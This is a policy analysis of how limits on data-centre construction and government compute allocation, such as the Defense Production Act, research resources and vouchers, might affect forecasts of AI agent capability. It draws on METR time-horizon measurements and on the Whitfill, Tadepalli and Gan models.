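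A reform bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would narrow these powers. The Congressional Research Service says the bill would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A new data centre takes about two years from approval to running chips, so officials would have to stop rationing before the capacity they had encouraged could open.

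Presidents have already turned to the Act in dealing with AI companies, though not to ration compute. In January 2024 the Biden administration used it to require reports on safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). It came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in a dispute over military use of the company's models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

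The Nvidia case in November came closer to rationing. The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials had discussed threatening the company with the Act to get Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive. One unnamed official said the government could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). A priority order on Nvidia would affect every AI developer waiting for its chips.

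For now, the government mostly uses the Act to pay for more supply. Congress provided $1 billion for it in 2025, and officials have spent the money on energy projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes up to $50 million for power lines that should add about 290 MW of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. At Epoch AI's typical cost, $50 million is about 0.4% of the price of a 290 MW data centre. If a site is delayed by a missing power line, such spending could produce more compute than any priority list.

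But several of these announcements also took place in closely contested districts, with local Republican candidates present. In *The Defense Production Act*, a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. A president who could direct compute as well as money would face the same temptation. The emergency electricity orders described earlier are narrower, since they come from a different law and last only days.

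### Public compute for researchers

Governments can also provide compute to users who can't afford it without ordering anyone else to give it up. The US National Science Foundation, with other federal agencies and technology companies, started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers propose projects, which compete on merit, as proposals for data centre sites do in Singapore. The winners get time on government supercomputers or credits for commercial cloud services.

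The plans were small compared with private spending. In 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, and not all of that was for computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $430 million every two weeks on training, research and internal use. Public compute can support university experiments and outside checks on AI models, but at this scale it isn't enough to train a model that competes with the largest companies' best.

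Several Chinese cities use vouchers instead. In late 2024 Shenzhen announced up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year in vouchers that cover part of what companies pay for computing to train AI models. The companies choose their own supplier, so officials don't have to allocate individual chips. If the supply of chips can't grow, though, vouchers push up the price of computing, and some of the subsidy goes to the data centres' owners. Vouchers also don't ease the US export controls that keep China short of the best chips.

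### Whether to allocate commercial compute by need

No one seems to have developed a proposal for a government to divide commercial AI compute among users by need, as the War Production Board divided steel. The closest ideas are more limited. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* discusses steering compute towards beneficial uses, and Dean and Larsen propose slowing AI development by moving compute from capability research to customers. New York's pause on permits exempts medical and research sites, but the exemption only affects who may build, not who may use the chips.

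In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a version of equal shares called "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. The right to sell makes this quite different from a wartime ration. Most people would probably sell their slice to a company that could pay more, so the scheme would mainly redistribute money, and computing power would go to roughly the same users as in an ordinary market.

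The best argument for allocation by need, as for equal rations, is that some users do valuable work but can't pay the market price. Research on AI safety may also deserve help, since its benefits go largely to people who don't pay for it. In an emergency such as a large cyberattack, the government might need compute faster than it could get it through ordinary contracts.

However, officials would have to compare needs that nobody can measure well, while every applicant claimed that its own need was urgent. Controls could also reduce future supply, because investors would have less reason to pay for a data centre if officials could later give its chips to somebody else at a low price. High rents in 2026 encouraged companies to build and rent out more capacity, and rents began to fall in November without any government allocation.

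A small public reserve would avoid most of these problems, much as the Korean War plan set aside metal for defence and left the rest to the market. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 38 GW of data centre capacity in 2027. One per cent of that would be 380 MW, more than the SpaceX data centre that eased Anthropic's shortage. Based on Epoch AI's figure for the yearly cost of a 1 GW site, the reserve would cost about $3.2 billion a year. The government could rent the capacity at market rates so that builders lose nothing, but Congress would have to provide more than seven times the yearly sum that the 2023 task force asked for.

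## What slower compute growth would do to forecasts of AI agents

Limits on data centres slow AI progress only to the extent that better models need more compute. Many forecasts of that progress use the time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

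### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and draws a curve of how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

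An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person. The even chance is an average over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

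Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025. METR needed the new tasks because its old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

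### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple link between research compute and time horizons. In their model, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*. If *A* doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice the compute. Suppose a 1% increase in *A* × *C* lengthens the horizon by γ%. Then

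growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute *E*. The model assumes that *A* improves at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β.

If experimental compute grows steadily and algorithms lag behind, the top of that fraction grows faster than the bottom, and algorithmic progress speeds up. If algorithms get ahead, progress slows down. It settles where the top and bottom grow at the same rate, which gives

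growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

The last step assumes that a developer keeps dividing its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, so that *C* and *E* grow at the same rate. Then

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates since 2019. If γ had been falling, horizon growth would have slowed even as compute grew steadily.

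With the paper's values of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as research compute. If research compute doubles every six months, horizons double every 6.8 months, close to the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, and each developer used nearly the same algorithms for all of its sizes. This let Whitfill and colleagues see what more training compute does when algorithms stay the same. If γ is constant, a log-log graph of the horizon against compute should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

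A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little data to make full use of its compute. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

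A curve with diminishing returns to compute fitted even better, at 97.2%. The test is fairly weak because it covers only two families and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projection from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on such tasks would come seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the trend line bends, the delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate grows from two years to seven.

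The dates are already outdated because they start from a seven-month doubling time. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. At the November pace of 3.6 months, agents would reach month-long tasks in September 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

### Losing compute once, or growing more slowly

Suppose a developer's research compute doubles every six months, roughly in line with the fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's compute spending. If the developer loses 10% of that compute once and then grows as before, it reaches each later level of compute 6 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.9, months late. In the model, this delays later advances in AI by at most 0.9 months.

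| Compute lost once | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Delay if it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 0.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 25% | 2.5 months | 3.7 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 9 months |

The second column of delays assumes growth closer to that of the world's total computing capacity in recent years. Rystad's worst case for Texas would leave the United States with about 4% less data centre capacity at the end of 2029. If AI developers lost the same share of their compute, they would fall behind by 10 to 16 days.

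A lasting slowdown is much more serious. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so going from a 27-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the horizon's growth rate halves, each doubling takes 7.2 months and the wait is about 19 months, until June 2028. For tasks that take a person a year, about 2,000 hours, the wait grows from 22 months to 45.

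### Whether compute still sets the pace

The original numbers can't explain the current pace. For time horizons to double every 3.6 months, research compute would have to double every 3.2 months, or grow nearly 14-fold a year. But Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose only about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. Either each unit of compute now increases time horizons more than it did, or something besides compute is speeding up research.

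Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, is probably part of the explanation. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures became two to three times as fast with reasoning models, which depend on this method and use more compute to answer. The gains were mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, as they can for most of METR's tasks.

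A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share thirtyfold without new chips, but it can't do so again once the share reaches 30%. If such increases are what sped up the growth of AI agents' time horizons, that growth will probably slow, and total compute will matter more again.

AI also helps with AI research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much this speeds up work at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, though other causes played a large part in late 2025.

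In May, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one big jump in ability might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured. METR's conclusion doesn't settle the question for the Whitfill model, which also includes compute for experiments.

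METR saw no significant shortage of compute for training or experiments that would hold back Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. But Anthropic was adding compute quickly, so this finding is weak evidence about a company that couldn't. METR also changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much".

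Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right and research depended only on labour, progress should have sped up by much more than a factor of two. They may be overestimating the model's help, or they may spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, which would mean compute still limits research.

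Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to their model. They gave labour about two-thirds of the weight in producing better algorithms and experimental compute one-third. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training still needs compute, and because OpenAI's staff had grown 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute.

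A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that compute deserves more weight than that. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If those two losses would hurt research equally, compute has about 59% of the weight. This estimate is rough because the choices were hypothetical.

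In a possible middle case, compute contributes as much to horizon growth as it did under the original numbers, and other sources provide the rest. If research compute doubles every six months, it accounts for about 53% of current growth. Halving compute growth would then stretch the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.9, and agents would reach month-long tasks in 13 months, compared with 19 if compute drove all the growth. This assumes that the other sources don't need compute, but AI research assistants do.

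### When AI does more of the research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with no growth in compute or human staff. In his model, AI can improve either by becoming capable of a larger share of research tasks or by getting more work out of each unit of compute on the tasks it already does. Research needs all the tasks, so a huge amount of work on some can't fully make up for too little on the rest.

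The table applies his formula, with his estimate of how poorly one task substitutes for another. Human researchers working without AI would produce 1.

| AI labour compared with human labour | Research output if AI can do half the tasks | Research output if AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 |
| 50 times as much | 5.2 | 42 |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise output above 5.9, because people still have to do the other half. Halving compute, which cuts AI labour from 100 to 50, then reduces research output by only 4%. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same cut reduces output by 39%. Limits on compute would therefore reduce research output more as AI took over more of the tasks.

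The acceleration can sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling on output set by the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli estimates the first return at 1.07 and the second at 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. The first estimate is barely above 1 and very uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations.

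Neither condition depends on how much compute there is, so in this model a limit on data centres could delay a self-sustaining acceleration but couldn't prevent one. However, Tadepalli counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for training and experiments. If those are what hold research back, 49% is probably too high.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does include research compute. It models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. Better models also speed up research, until it is ten times as fast for the same compute. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates.

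Working through both models gives very different delays:

| Growth in compute | Whitfill model: from 27-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks | Gan's model: the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| The same, after losing 10% once | 10.4 months | 18.6 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 19 months | 22.5 months |
| None | Progress gradually fades | 32 months |

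Halving compute growth doubles the forecast wait for more capable AI agents in the Whitfill model but lengthens it by only a quarter in Gan's, where much of the speedup in research comes from better AI models. If Gan's assumptions are more accurate, limits on construction would delay these agents much less once AI could do most machine learning engineering.

Gan mainly studies an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. Each country's compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can catch up. A follower that would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause would need only 5.7 months two years later. The other country then has less time to respond, so both have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement stops being worth the cost after 18.9 months.

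Slower construction would help such an agreement last. If the follower's compute doubled every year instead of every six months, and nothing else in the example changed, the agreement would be worthwhile for at least 38 months. An American moratorium wouldn't have this effect if the United States were ahead, because the effect depends on how fast the follower's compute grows.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

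The forecasts also depend on how well METR's results apply to ordinary work. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%.

A curve like METR's, drawn through the two October figures, passes 50% at a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The March figures give about 50 minutes, so this horizon doubled roughly every five months. These estimates are very rough because each curve rests on only two points. If researchers gave their agents harder work as the agents improved, the true growth was faster.

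Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. Real work is messier than a test with clear instructions. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

The choice of measure affects whether the permit refusals of 2026 come early enough to slow AI agents' progress. On METR's trend, agents reach month-long tasks in September 2027 and year-long tasks in October 2028. Most of the sites refused permits this December would not have opened until around the end of 2028. On the trend in OpenAI's figures, agents reach month-long tasks around May 2029 and year-long tasks near the end of 2030, so losing those sites could delay the year-long tasks considerably if nobody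 built replacements elsewhere.

### The best model and who can use it

A compute shortage could reduce the number of agents much more than it delayed the best model. The number of agents a developer can run with a trained model depends on the developer's inference compute and how much each agent uses. More chips and greater efficiency have together been increasing the world's capacity to run agents 4.6-fold a year.

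If compute growth halved, from 2.6-fold a year to about 1.6-fold, and efficiency kept improving about 1.8-fold a year, capacity for agents would still grow about 2.9-fold a year. After two years, the world could run about 8 times as many agents as now, compared with 21 times as many without the slowdown. The best AI model might be only a few months behind schedule, depending on which of the models above is right, but there would be more than 60% fewer agents than expected.

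Most organisations already cannot afford the most intensive use of agents. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. That comes to about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day. A university group would have to pay those prices, while OpenAI pays only for running the chips. If OpenAI's margins resembled Anthropic's, the median researcher's agents would cost it about $360 a day, though it would also give up whatever it could have earned by selling that capacity.

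Customers with less money can choose a weaker model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the top Anthropic and OpenAI models at $40 per million output tokens and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at $4.50. Anthropic's previous version cost $50, so the best agents were still getting cheaper in November. If compute became scarcer, the price of the best models would probably level off or rise, and more people would have to use smaller or older ones.

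Some of the best models aren't for sale. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it used internally but hadn't released by the time of METR's report. A shortage of inference compute would give a developer one more reason to keep its best model for its own researchers. The best models could then keep improving on schedule inside a few companies while the public saw much slower progress.

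### How developers could protect their research

A developer can also take compute from its customers. Suppose it has 100 units and divides them as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, with about 66 for research and internal use and 34 for customers. If it loses 10 units and leaves research untouched, customers get 24, a cut of nearly 30%. The next model arrives on time, but users face tighter limits or higher prices.

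Shifting compute from customers to research works much less well against a lasting slowdown. If the developer's total compute starts to double every 12 months but it wants research compute to keep doubling every six, research would take a growing share of the total and leave nothing for customers after about seven months. The developer would have to stop well before that, because customers' payments and investors' hopes of future revenue help pay for its chips. It could raise prices to lose less revenue, but businesses that have built products on its models might move to a competitor with spare capacity.

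Safety research uses the same chips and brings in little revenue, so it might also get less compute. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed gives half its compute to capability research and 5% to safety. Moving half of the safety share to capability research would speed up capability progress by about 2.5% and slow the growth of safety knowledge by about 15%.
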